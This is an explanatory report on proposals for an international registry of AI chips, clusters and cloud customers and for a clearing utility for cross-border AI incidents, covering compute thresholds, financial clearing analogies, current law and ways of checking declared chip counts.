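# Proposals for an international compute registry and a clearing utility for systemic AI incidents

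## What a compute registry and an incident clearing utility are

An international compute registry would be an official record of large holdings of AI chips and their owners. Some versions would also record what the chips are used for. A clearing utility for systemic AI incidents would be a shared body that collects reports of AI failures that affect many countries, works out which reports concern the same failure, and passes the result to the governments and firms that need it. It might also settle the losses. Neither exists. Researchers have described the registry in some detail, including in a proposal for a Global Compute Registry, but they have done little to develop the idea of a clearing utility.

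A hypothetical case shows what the registry and the clearing utility would be for. A company trains an AI model in one country and runs it on rented chips in a second. Firms in ten other countries have connected the model to their billing and delivery software. A faulty update causes the model to corrupt their records, and some of the firms can no longer pay or supply their customers.

Anyone who wants to stop the damage has to know where the model runs. The developer knows, but the affected firms can't tell because they reach the model over the internet. The owner of the data centre knows who rents the chips, though perhaps not what the tenant does with them. Chips are often owned by one company and used by another. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little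 of the hardware they use and rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI also lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the data centre Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. Outsiders can only estimate who uses which chips. For Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI gives a range from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million "H100 equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

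Ten national authorities might each receive a complaint that looks like a local software fault. In many countries, there is no obvious place to send such a complaint. In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) described federal systems for tracking aviation incidents and medical-device failures but no central database for AI. A nonprofit, the Future Society, was asking the government to create one.

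The last problem is compensation. The losses may exceed everything the developer owns, and the injured firms would have to pursue it under several legal systems at once. The firms that reached a court first might take all of the developer's assets and leave nothing for the rest.

A registry would help with finding the model. A clearing utility would deal with the warnings and perhaps with the money.

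### Why compute can be governed

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. During training, software passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A training run is one complete training process. The usual measure of its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

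Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second have a combined speed of 10^19 operations a second. At full speed, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below full speed and take longer. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at approximately 5×10^26 FLOP, which is fifty times 10^25.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the standard case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024). They argued that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to an AI system (data, algorithms and human talent) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few suppliers produce it.

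Large computing clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building, permits and a power connection. An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. A bigger problem is that most large data centres do general computing, so a satellite image doesn't show whether the machines inside are training an AI model or hosting websites.

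Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut users off from it, and because two users can't use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and each type of chip has a measurable speed. From a count, they can estimate what a cluster could train. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent.

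The 2024 paper described a chip supply chain with a single company at each of two critical points. TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon and which only the Dutch company ASML made. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use.

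Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, finds that TSMC still fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Tom's Hardware still describes ASML as the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines. Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at over 60% at the end of 2025. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 90%, because it covers all AI chips in use, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves, while the earlier figure covered only the GPU market.

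A registry would get much closer to a count of AI chips by counting at the packaging stage than at the factories that make processor dies. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies. Most advanced dies therefore go into products other than these companies' AI chips, and a count at the factory would include many irrelevant products.

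Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data miss some owners, but if the figure is roughly right, honest entries from these five companies would cover most of the world's AI compute. The entries would soon be out of date, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

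A compute registry could leave out small users. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that took part in the 2024 work, says the concern is industrial-scale computing, not games consoles or small academic clusters. It says data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022.

It is less clear how much this helps with incidents. The properties are strongest for training, which needs a great many closely connected chips, but Sastry and colleagues suggest that running a single copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen. They expect compute governance to work poorly on small deployments, especially when anyone can download the model. Size also appears to be an imperfect guide to ability. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the internal numbers that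 training adjusts). This fits what critics of compute-based rules would predict, but it doesn't settle the point, because parameters are not the same as training compute.

In the made-up case, a registry would give investigators a list of places where the model could be running and the names of the owners to call. To identify the model, they would also need the cloud provider to report who uses its chips and for what. Sastry and colleagues wrote that if investigators can trace harmful outputs to a particular model, a regulator could work with the compute provider to shut the system down at once and find out who deployed it. They listed an international chip registry as one of twelve possible mechanisms, but said they differed significantly among themselves over which, if any, would be desirable.

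### What clearing means in finance

Clearing takes place after two parties agree a trade and before money changes hands. A shared body called the clearing house matches what everyone owes, reduces it to the smallest set of payments and guarantees those payments.

Suppose A owes B 10, B owes C 10, and C owes A 8. If everyone pays in full, 28 changes hands. But most of that money goes round in a circle, and the parties end up with A down 2, B even, and C up 2.

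| Party | Owes | Has coming in | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | pays 2 |
| B | 10 | 10 | zero |
| C | 8 | 10 | receives 2 |

After netting, one payment of 2 from A to C does the work of all three debts, and B drops out.

Netting makes the most difference when somebody fails. Without it, if A goes bankrupt before paying B, B, which was counting on that 10 to pay C, may default as well, even though its books balanced. C would then end up short because of A's failure, despite having no claim on A. With netting, A's bankruptcy can cost the others at most 2.

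C could still lose that 2, so the clearing house guarantees it. The clearing house places itself between the parties, so that A owes 2 to the clearing house and the clearing house owes 2 to C. If A fails, the clearing house still pays C, first from collateral that A had to deposit beforehand and then, if that runs out, from its own capital and a fund that all members pay into. Drawing on the common fund is called mutualisation, because the members share a loss that one of them cannot pay.

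The guarantee covers only debts that members have brought to the clearing house, and it holds only if there is enough money to back it. It also makes everyone depend on one institution. Regulators counted a few dozen operational outages at clearing houses in one year, according to *Clearing house power-downs raise fears among members*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. All were brief and did little damage, but an extended shutdown would be worse.

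### Information clearing and loss clearing

Carried over to AI, the word "clearing" could mean two quite different jobs.

Information clearing means collecting and matching incident reports. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, though definitions vary and some include near misses. In the made-up case, ten authorities file reports that look unrelated. The utility compares them, finds that every affected firm was using the same version of the same model, and sends a single warning to all concerned. Matching reduces ten reports to one incident, much as netting reduces three debts to one payment. A central body also reduces the number of connections needed. The case involves twelve states, counting the countries where the model was trained and hosted. They would need 66 separate channels to contact each other directly, but only twelve to communicate through a hub.

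Loss clearing deals with money, but it is only partly like clearing in finance. A financial clearing house starts with debts whose size the parties have fixed by contract. After an AI incident, nobody yet knows who is liable or for how much, so there is nothing to clear until a court, an insurer or a formula agreed in advance has determined who owes what.

Even then, netting may achieve little. It works for A, B and C because their debts run in a circle, whereas the debts from an AI incident run mostly one way, from the developer to the firms it harmed. If the developer owes ten firms 10 each and has only 40, netting would not reduce the 100 it owes. Knock-on debts between the firms, such as those owed by a carrier that failed to deliver to a shop, could partly cancel. The guarantee would still be useful, but someone other than the developer would have to be ready to pay the missing 60. Loss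 clearing for AI would therefore be more like an insurance pool than the daily business of a clearing house.

States could set up information clearing without ever taking on the second job. Information clearing is easier to imagine because it doesn't require states to agree on fault.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

The word "systemic" also has two meanings. In the European Union's AI Act, it describes a risk that certain models pose. Article 3(65) defines this risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the products that other companies build on the models. The Act's *Article 51* presumes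 that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. This is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed or added a few other definitions in Article 3 but not this one.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A model can therefore pose systemic risk for years without causing harm.

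In finance, "systemic" describes how a failure spreads. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace this usage through several definitions. The finance scholars Kaufman and Scott wrote of breakdowns in an entire system rather than in its individual parts. After the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz described an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. In these accounts, a failure spreads because of how the parts connect, and the trigger may be quite small.

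The two senses can lead to opposite answers. An old, unremarkable model that a hundred banks use to screen payments would fall far below 10^25 FLOP and probably outside the Act's definition, yet its failure would disrupt all hundred banks at the same time. A far larger model with a handful of users would meet the Act's presumption but could fail without anyone else noticing. Hacker and colleagues think the Act has this wrong, since smaller models can also do harm that spreads. They accept that a compute threshold can be a sensible way to decide which companies bear the heaviest duties, as long as it isn't treated as a test of where systemic risk lies. They also read the Act as requiring more than high capability before a model counts as systemically risky, so the larger model might not count even though it meets the presumption.

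The financial sense of "systemic" suits a clearing utility, because the utility would exist to deal with failures that spread. A systemic incident is therefore an AI incident, involving a model of any size, whose effects spread across firms, sectors or countries so that no single party can contain it.

### An idea without a settled design

Nobody appears to have published a design for AI incidents under the name "clearing utility". The closest proposals concern incident reporting. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, by Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, calls for global incident reporting by financial regulators. Its main example is the plunge in Japanese and US share prices on 5 August 2024. The International Monetary Fund linked the plunge to algorithmic trading, but existing databases of AI incidents omit it. Those databases rely on crowdsourcing, and volunteers can easily overlook a market fall with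 no obvious cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, offers a general framework for building such systems and includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did.

The clearing utility is therefore still an idea, and any account of how it would work has to be pieced together from these reporting proposals, from others on international escalation and loss sharing, and from older institutions in finance, nuclear safety and health. More has been written about the registry, but no group of states has agreed to build either one.

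The compute registry and the clearing utility are for now stated aims that guide present steps but bind nobody to a design, a date or an outcome. A commitment would be specific enough for others to tell if it was broken, and breaking it would have consequences.

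## What an international compute registry would record

A compute registry could list AI chips, the clusters that contain them (groups of chips wired together to work on one task), the customers who rent them, or the training runs they carry out. The proposals combine these lists in different ways, and the choice matters because each list relies on reports from a different company and gives investigators different information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) similarly treats the location of exported chips, the legitimacy of their users and the purpose of the computing as separate things to check.

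### Chips

The smallest possible entry covers a single chip. *OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong that proposes an international non-profit to register AI chips and their owners, describes such an entry in the most detail. The manufacturer would create the entry when it makes the chip, by submitting a unique identifier and the chip's details. Most manufacturers already give their chips serial numbers, and a register could start with those. A better identifier would be hard to remove or forge, and software could read it remotely.

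After that, the entry would be updated whenever the chip changes hands. Buyer and seller would normally both confirm a sale, since a seller acting alone could claim to have passed on chips that it still held. Each buyer would prove its identity once, when it opens an account, and name the people who really control it, which makes shell companies less useful. Notice of a sale should reach the register within about seven days. Owners would also report lost, stolen or destroyed chips. A report covering many chips might prompt an investigation, because a false claim of destruction is an easy way to remove chips from the register.

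To avoid registering every gamer who buys a powerful graphics chip, the OHGOOD plan would let a chip leave the register when it went to a low-risk owner, based on the type of chip, the size of the order and what the seller knows about the buyer. The register would keep a reference, such as the shop's order number, in case the chip later turned up in an AI laboratory. A high-risk company that bought the chip second-hand would have to re-register it.

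Chip entries would add up to a total for each owner and country. The Bennett School (2024) at Cambridge, presenting the report by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, described an audited international registry that would show precisely how much compute countries and companies have at any moment. But such a registry would not show whether Anthropic or a supermarket was using a chip that Amazon owns.

### Clusters

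A cluster registry needs far fewer entries, because one entry can cover a site with 100,000 chips. Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, proposed a Global Compute Registry to which owners would report each cluster's location and compute capacity. Owners would report again when a cluster changed hands, especially when part of it went to a country outside the scheme. They mention only changes of possession, but the registry would also need to record expansions to stay accurate, because the large owners are adding chips quickly.

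Computing capacity is usually measured by peak speed, in operations per second. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that memory speed and the speed of the links between chips also limit what a cluster can train. Because these measures are complex and variable, they propose leaving them out of any legal trigger and using them in closer investigations.

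A cluster list shows where somebody could train or run a large model. It doesn't show whether anybody is doing so.

### Cloud customers

Cloud providers would report who uses their chips, because only the company renting them out knows. Behrens and colleagues would include this list of users in their registry. Owners of large clusters would report every grant of access, to both domestic and foreign users, together with verification of the user's identity and the type of use. For example, the type of use might be training a general or specialised model, with its expected applications and risks. This requirement follows the "know your customer" rule in banking, which requires banks to establish who their clients are. Al Ramiah and colleagues would apply it only to customers who use more than a set amount of compute, and would have providers keep logs of use for each verified identity.

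Rentals change much faster than ownership, and some last only an hour. OHGOOD would let customers authorise the provider to write entries to their accounts. The provider would record a rental's start within about seven days and its end once known, and would report any extension.

In the hypothetical case of the faulty update, investigators would need this list most, but seven days would be too long. The developer could have moved the model to other chips by then, and investigators would still have to telephone the provider. The list would also omit the injured firms, because they are the developer's customers, not the cloud provider's.

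### Training runs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a duty for developers to notify the government before a frontier training run, meaning one larger than any so far. The notice could later expand into a risk assessment, with evidence about the model's expected capabilities, the project's security and the plans for testing.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related national register that would apply later in the process, to finished models, which developers would have to register before release. Developers would give their own details, the number of parameters, the compute used for training and later retraining, the amount and origin of the data, and a broad description of the model's architecture. They would also report the hardware, the model's security, test results, the model's functions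 and how they monitor it after release. They would confirm or correct their entries twice a year, and within a family of models they could keep full entries for only the most capable ones.

It matters when a model is registered, because one that a company trains and then uses only on its own premises would appear in a list of training runs but perhaps never in a list of released models. McKernon and colleagues think their registry could help countries respond together to an unforeseen AI incident, and it would help identify the model and its developer. However, the hardware field covers the machines used for development, and the copies causing the damage may be running elsewhere.

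### Four designs

Behrens and colleagues wanted the G7 countries to back an International Compute Governance Consortium, open to every country, which would run the Global Compute Registry. The consortium would first find out who controls compute and who has access to it, then use the findings to write standards for responsible use. It would also publish an annual report on the world's total compute and its likely growth. A second programme, the Compute Resource Impact Assessment, would set and revise thresholds for high-risk training and study compute's uneven distribution across regions and its environmental impact. Behrens and colleagues consider it essential that countries such as China take part.

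Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement builds on export controls and is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. The agreement would grow in four phases. Phase 1 would give each chip a unique ID and set up a registry to track it from the factory to the data centre to destruction. Alongside this phase, members would share limited, aggregated information about data centres and large cloud computing jobs. Phase 2 would add random audits and a chain of custody, in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. Phase 3 would require security features in the chips, and phase 4 would cut off states that stay outside the agency.

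Belfield argues that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start a registry. That list is now out of date because it omits Oracle, which is among the five largest owners in Epoch AI's figures, and SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 1. Nvidia's reports would cover its sales to both companies, but not necessarily what they did with the chips afterwards. Belfield also thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. A registry run by such an agency would probably miss the chips that Chinese firms make for themselves, a large gap for an international record.

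A treaty could make companies take part in the OHGOOD register, but the post also describes a deposit scheme meant to require less diplomacy, since it needs agreement at only one stage of the supply chain. The manufacturer would pay, say, 5% of a chip's price into the scheme, and the chip's owner would get the money back in five yearly instalments. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, repaid at $400 a year. An unclaimed instalment would be a warning that the register's operators had lost track of the chip.

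Al Ramiah and colleagues have the most drastic aim, which is to create a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop training runs above a set limit. They divide the record-keeping between several systems. Chipmakers would report production volumes, specifications and sales to a Global Compute Supply Registry. After the sale, a chain-of-custody database would record each chip's serial number, ownership history, transfers and declared purpose. Cloud providers would vet and log their customers. An international body would track chipmaking equipment, such as extreme ultraviolet machines, so that nobody could build up an unrecorded supply. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that most of the tracking would have to be automatic, since factories make millions of these chips a year.

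| Design | What it lists | Who reports | What triggers an update | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Compute Registry (Behrens and colleagues) | Clusters, with location and capacity; users and type of use | Owners of large clusters | A change of possession or a new grant of access | Transparency, then standards |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Chips by unique ID; aggregated data on data centres and cloud jobs | Chip producers, sellers and resellers | Each transfer, up to destruction | Keeping advanced chips from states outside the agreement |
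| Non-profit register (*OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*) | Chips, their owners and renters | Manufacturers, buyers, sellers and cloud providers | Manufacture, sale, rental or destruction | Accessible information on who controls chips |
| "Pause button" (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Chip production, individual chips, cloud customers and chipmaking equipment | Chipmakers, chip owners, equipment suppliers and cloud providers | Production, transfer or a request for large-scale access | Stopping training above a limit |

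None of the four proposals would record training runs as separate entries. Behrens and colleagues come closest with their type-of-use field, while Belfield leaves notices of training runs to domestic regulation.

### Where to draw the line for clusters

Every version needs a rule about which clusters are large enough to list. The rule usually starts from a training threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, and works back to the hardware:

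time to reach the threshold = threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a cluster achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each would together perform 4×10^19 useful operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. At the same utilisation, 10,000 chips would take ten times as long.

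| Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |

Any cluster can reach the threshold if it runs long enough, so a regulator has to judge how long a developer would be willing to wait. For a wait of 90 days, the formula gives a reporting line of about 32,000 chips for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and about 3,200 for 10^25. If some developers would wait a year, the line for 10^26 falls to about 8,000 chips. Setting the line in operations per second is safer than setting it in chips, because a cluster of faster chips could stay below the same chip count while doing more computing.

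Al Ramiah and colleagues say that regulatory proposals often use a threshold of 10^20 operations a second for clusters, which is the peak speed of the 100,000-chip cluster above. Under such a rule, the owner of 10,000 chips could train a model past the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month, and past 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, without ever listing the cluster.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft at the other extreme, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, monitor it from 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a set of notes to a similar draft treaty, calculates that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Assuming 50% utilisation, these figures imply a speed of nearly 2×10^15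 operations a second for each chip. That is about twice the round number used above, because the calculation is based on a low-precision number format in which the chip runs faster. A registry would have to specify the number format, or two owners could honestly report different capacities for identical machines.

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. Finding everyone above it would be harder. According to the same notes, sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably easy, but it is unclear how easy sites with 1,000 would be, and those with fewer than 100 would likely be difficult. One approach suggested in the notes is for states to start with the largest sites and work down, with a deadline of ten days for those above 100,000 H100-equivalents and thirty more days for those above 10,000. This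 would give small owners more time to hide their chips.

Developers could also split one training run across several sites that each stay below the threshold. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a chip registry handles this better than a cluster registry because splitting a run is inefficient and takes more chips in total.

A registration threshold set for training is much too high for incidents, since a finished model may need only a few dozen chips to run. If those chips are in a large commercial data centre, the registry would list the building, and the provider's customer records could show who is running the model. A copy on a company's own small server would appear in neither the registry nor those records.

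### Compute as a weakening proxy

All of these thresholds use compute to estimate what a model can do, and critics object that it is becoming a less reliable measure. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or training spread across many sites.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains how laws fail in this way. In 1992, the US Congress wrote a law to collect royalties on machines that made digital copies of music. It designed the law around digital audio tape recorders, which it expected to become common in homes, and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court found that the law didn't apply because the Rio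 copied its music from a hard drive. A rule about clusters in a single building could fail in the same way once developers train across several buildings. Proxies can still be useful, according to the article. A speed limit of 55 is a crude substitute for "drive safely", but it is much easier to follow and enforce.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the compute threshold regularly. When a model matched an earlier one on a broad set of tests with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold accordingly. This is reasonable, but under the formula a lower threshold also lowers the reporting line. If developers learned to get the same results with a third of the compute, the training threshold would drop from 10^26 to about 3.3×10^25 FLOP, and the reporting line for a 90-day run would drop from 32,000 chips to about 11,000. After a few more such reductions, the registry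 would have to cover sites that are hard to find.

Training thresholds would be the part of a registry most weakened if a model's ability no longer depended on its training compute. A record that a company owns 50,000 chips, or rents them to a particular customer, would still be accurate. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, and says that people will get round any single point of control. It still includes compute thresholds among the layers of control it suggests. A poor proxy matters less when a registry is used to find running models than when it is used to decide which models are dangerous.

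### What the law already requires

An international registry would draw mostly on records that national governments collect, and in late 2026 they collect less than the 2024 proposals assumed. Behrens and colleagues cited US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, as a precedent. The order required owners of large clusters to report the clusters' location and total capacity. Belfield, writing in September 2024, also lists duties under the order to notify the government of frontier training runs and of large cloud jobs for foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the nearest thing to a national cluster registry in the United States before it had properly begun.

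The US government now gets information about compute abroad through export controls. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports on a rule aimed at sales to third-party data centres, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason is the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Exporters don't need a licence for sales in those five countries to qualifying companies with US headquarters, but they have to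 report those sales.

These duties produce records similar to a registry's chip and customer entries for part of the world. They cover transactions that the government wants to control and leave out clusters inside the United States, so they don't amount to a registry. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the 10^26 FLOP figure to define which developers it covers, but it requires safety plans and incident reports, not an inventory of chips.

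The EU has the start of a list of training runs. Behrens and colleagues note that the AI Act requires developers of models above the threshold to notify the European Commission. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that the Commission can update the threshold without a full vote in Parliament. Because the duty applies to models, it does not give the Commission a list of chips, clusters or cloud customers.

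In 2024, Belfield found a compute threshold in a draft Chinese AI law, but nobody has to report under a draft. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to register the algorithms behind public-facing services that can influence opinion, regardless of how much compute went into them.

These records would be hard to combine even if every government agreed to share them. EU notices identify models, while US export records identify shipments and buyers, and the two have no common field that would let an official look up a model and find the chips it runs on. A shared format for identifiers may be the most useful thing an international body could supply at the start, and it would require little from governments.

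### Listing chips or listing uses

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) compared nine areas of AI policy in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* to find which gain most from international cooperation. Behrens, who proposed the Global Compute Registry, is a co-author. The comparison used four factors: effects that cross borders, regulatory arbitrage (firms moving to wherever the rules are weakest), uneven capacity among governments, and the need for national rules to fit together. It found strong benefits for compute-provider oversight, content provenance (showing where content came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the institutes involved, concludes in a summary with the same title that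 these last four should be governed nationally or at least less internationally.

If this is right, an international registry should concentrate on cloud customers and their uses and leave the chips to national governments. The four factors make the case for provider oversight fairly clear. A developer turned away by providers in one country can rent chips in another. Only the country that hosts the data centre can easily demand the provider's records, and many countries host very little compute. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines this unevenness and how governing AI through compute relies on states that have the hardware on their territory. All ten countries in the made-up case could suffer the damage without having a relevant data centre to inspect.

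So few companies make chips that the handful of states where they operate could probably count most new chips without information from anyone else.

I would be too quick, though, to conclude that chips don't belong in the registry.

 

Governments could disagree about who should get chips and still share a count of them. The customer list depends on the chip list, because no one would know to request records from a provider that was missing from every register. One workable division would have the chip-producing states keep the chip lists in a common format, while an international body collected reports from the large providers about their largest customers.

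Cooperation on that scale has drawbacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions lost sovereignty, less room for regulatory experiments and slow negotiations between countries with different priorities. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests a "club approach", in which countries that accept the oversight scheme get access to the most advanced chips. The offer is attractive only while the United States and its partners keep their lead in making these chips.

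### Who could see the entries

OHGOOD would publish the full register by default, although a list of the world's largest AI sites would also be useful to spies, thieves and, in a war, anyone choosing targets. It points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors, and that public records of internet addresses reveal where some military equipment is connected.

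A hostile government would learn little from the addresses of the biggest sites, which weakens the security objection to registering them. *Article V Chip Consolidation* notes that many sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are already public knowledge, and that intelligence services can probably track those with around 10,000. A hostile government would learn more from the other fields, such as the customers' names, the purpose of a training run or, in the model registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues, a description of the security protecting the model. They recommend keeping that registry confidential.

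OHGOOD also describes narrower forms of access. Each state might see only the entries for its own territory, all members of a treaty might see everything, or vetted organisations might apply for particular data. Another option is to have no central list. Under the nuclear treaty, as the post explains, states keep their own registers of material and share data with the agency. A break-in would then expose only one country's records. After an incident, the international body could query every national register, for example to find out which provider hosts a particular model, and pass on the answers. Sharing only aggregated totals, as Belfield suggests for data centres, would be safer still, but those totals could not be used to locate a faulty model.

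### Permits and caps

A registry would not itself restrict anyone, but several of its supporters see it as preparation for rules that would. Behrens and colleagues hope it will lay the groundwork for an organisation that manages access to compute. In the fourth phase of Belfield's proposal, a state would have to take part in the agency before it could accumulate advanced chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments agree on production quotas for advanced chips and license manufacturers to fill them, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled substances. They also describe offline licensing, in which each chip comes with a budget of operations and stops or slows down once the budget is used up. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation performs about 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. A regulator could issue budgets of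 that size and refuse to renew them for an owner who broke the rules.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a draft that would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of compute. The draft agreement on superintelligence sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of the compute used in the largest known training run. Under *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, members could normally sell chips to each other, but there is no such presumption for chipmaking equipment. Chips go out of date in a few years, but a country that acquired a factory and then left the treaty could keep making new ones.

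McKernon and colleagues keep licensing out of their model registry so that developers have to provide little more than information they already have. Another reason to separate the two, at least at first, is that a company that expects its registry entry to determine its quota has a motive to misreport from the beginning. It would overstate its holdings if it expected quotas to be based on past ownership, and understate them if it expected a cap.

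## How the registry's entries would be checked

If companies expect their entries to determine what they may own, governments can't take the entries on trust. They need verification, in which someone other than the reporter checks that a report is true and complete. Completeness needs a separate check, because an inspector who visits a declared data centre can test whether its entry is true but won't learn there about a second one that the owner left out.

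*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 possible mechanisms into three groups: monitoring (seeing how chips are used), verification (confirming claims about that use) and enforcement (preventing or punishing breaches). It also rates how ready each mechanism is. "Currently deployable" means that at least a working prototype exists, and "near-term" means that the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature and take the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Secret work by chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along.

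### Comparing sales with declarations

The least intrusive check needs no access to any building. Chipmakers report how many chips they have shipped, owners declare how many they hold, and an auditor compares the two. Some difference is normal, because chips break, go out of use or sit in warehouses:

unexplained chips = shipped − declared − retired − lost or destroyed − in transit

The table applies this to one type of chip over three years. All its figures are invented, including the rates of loss and retirement.

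| Sold to | Shipped | Declared | Retired | Lost or destroyed | In transit | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | 800,000 | 758,000 | 27,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| Other direct buyers | 140,000 | 128,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Customers of resellers | 60,000 | 44,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 930,000 | 34,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

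The unexplained chips are only 1.5% of the total, but if they were all in one cluster, they could train a model past the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 19 days, at the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier. More likely, many of them reflect clerical errors.

An inspector would start with the resellers, whose customers can't account for 18% of what they bought, compared with about 0.1% for the large cloud companies. Serial numbers would show which chips are missing. The inspector could ask each reseller for the invoices for those chips, then ask the buyers where the chips are. The inspector should also check the 40,000 chips that owners have written off, since the only evidence for those write-offs so far is the owners' word.

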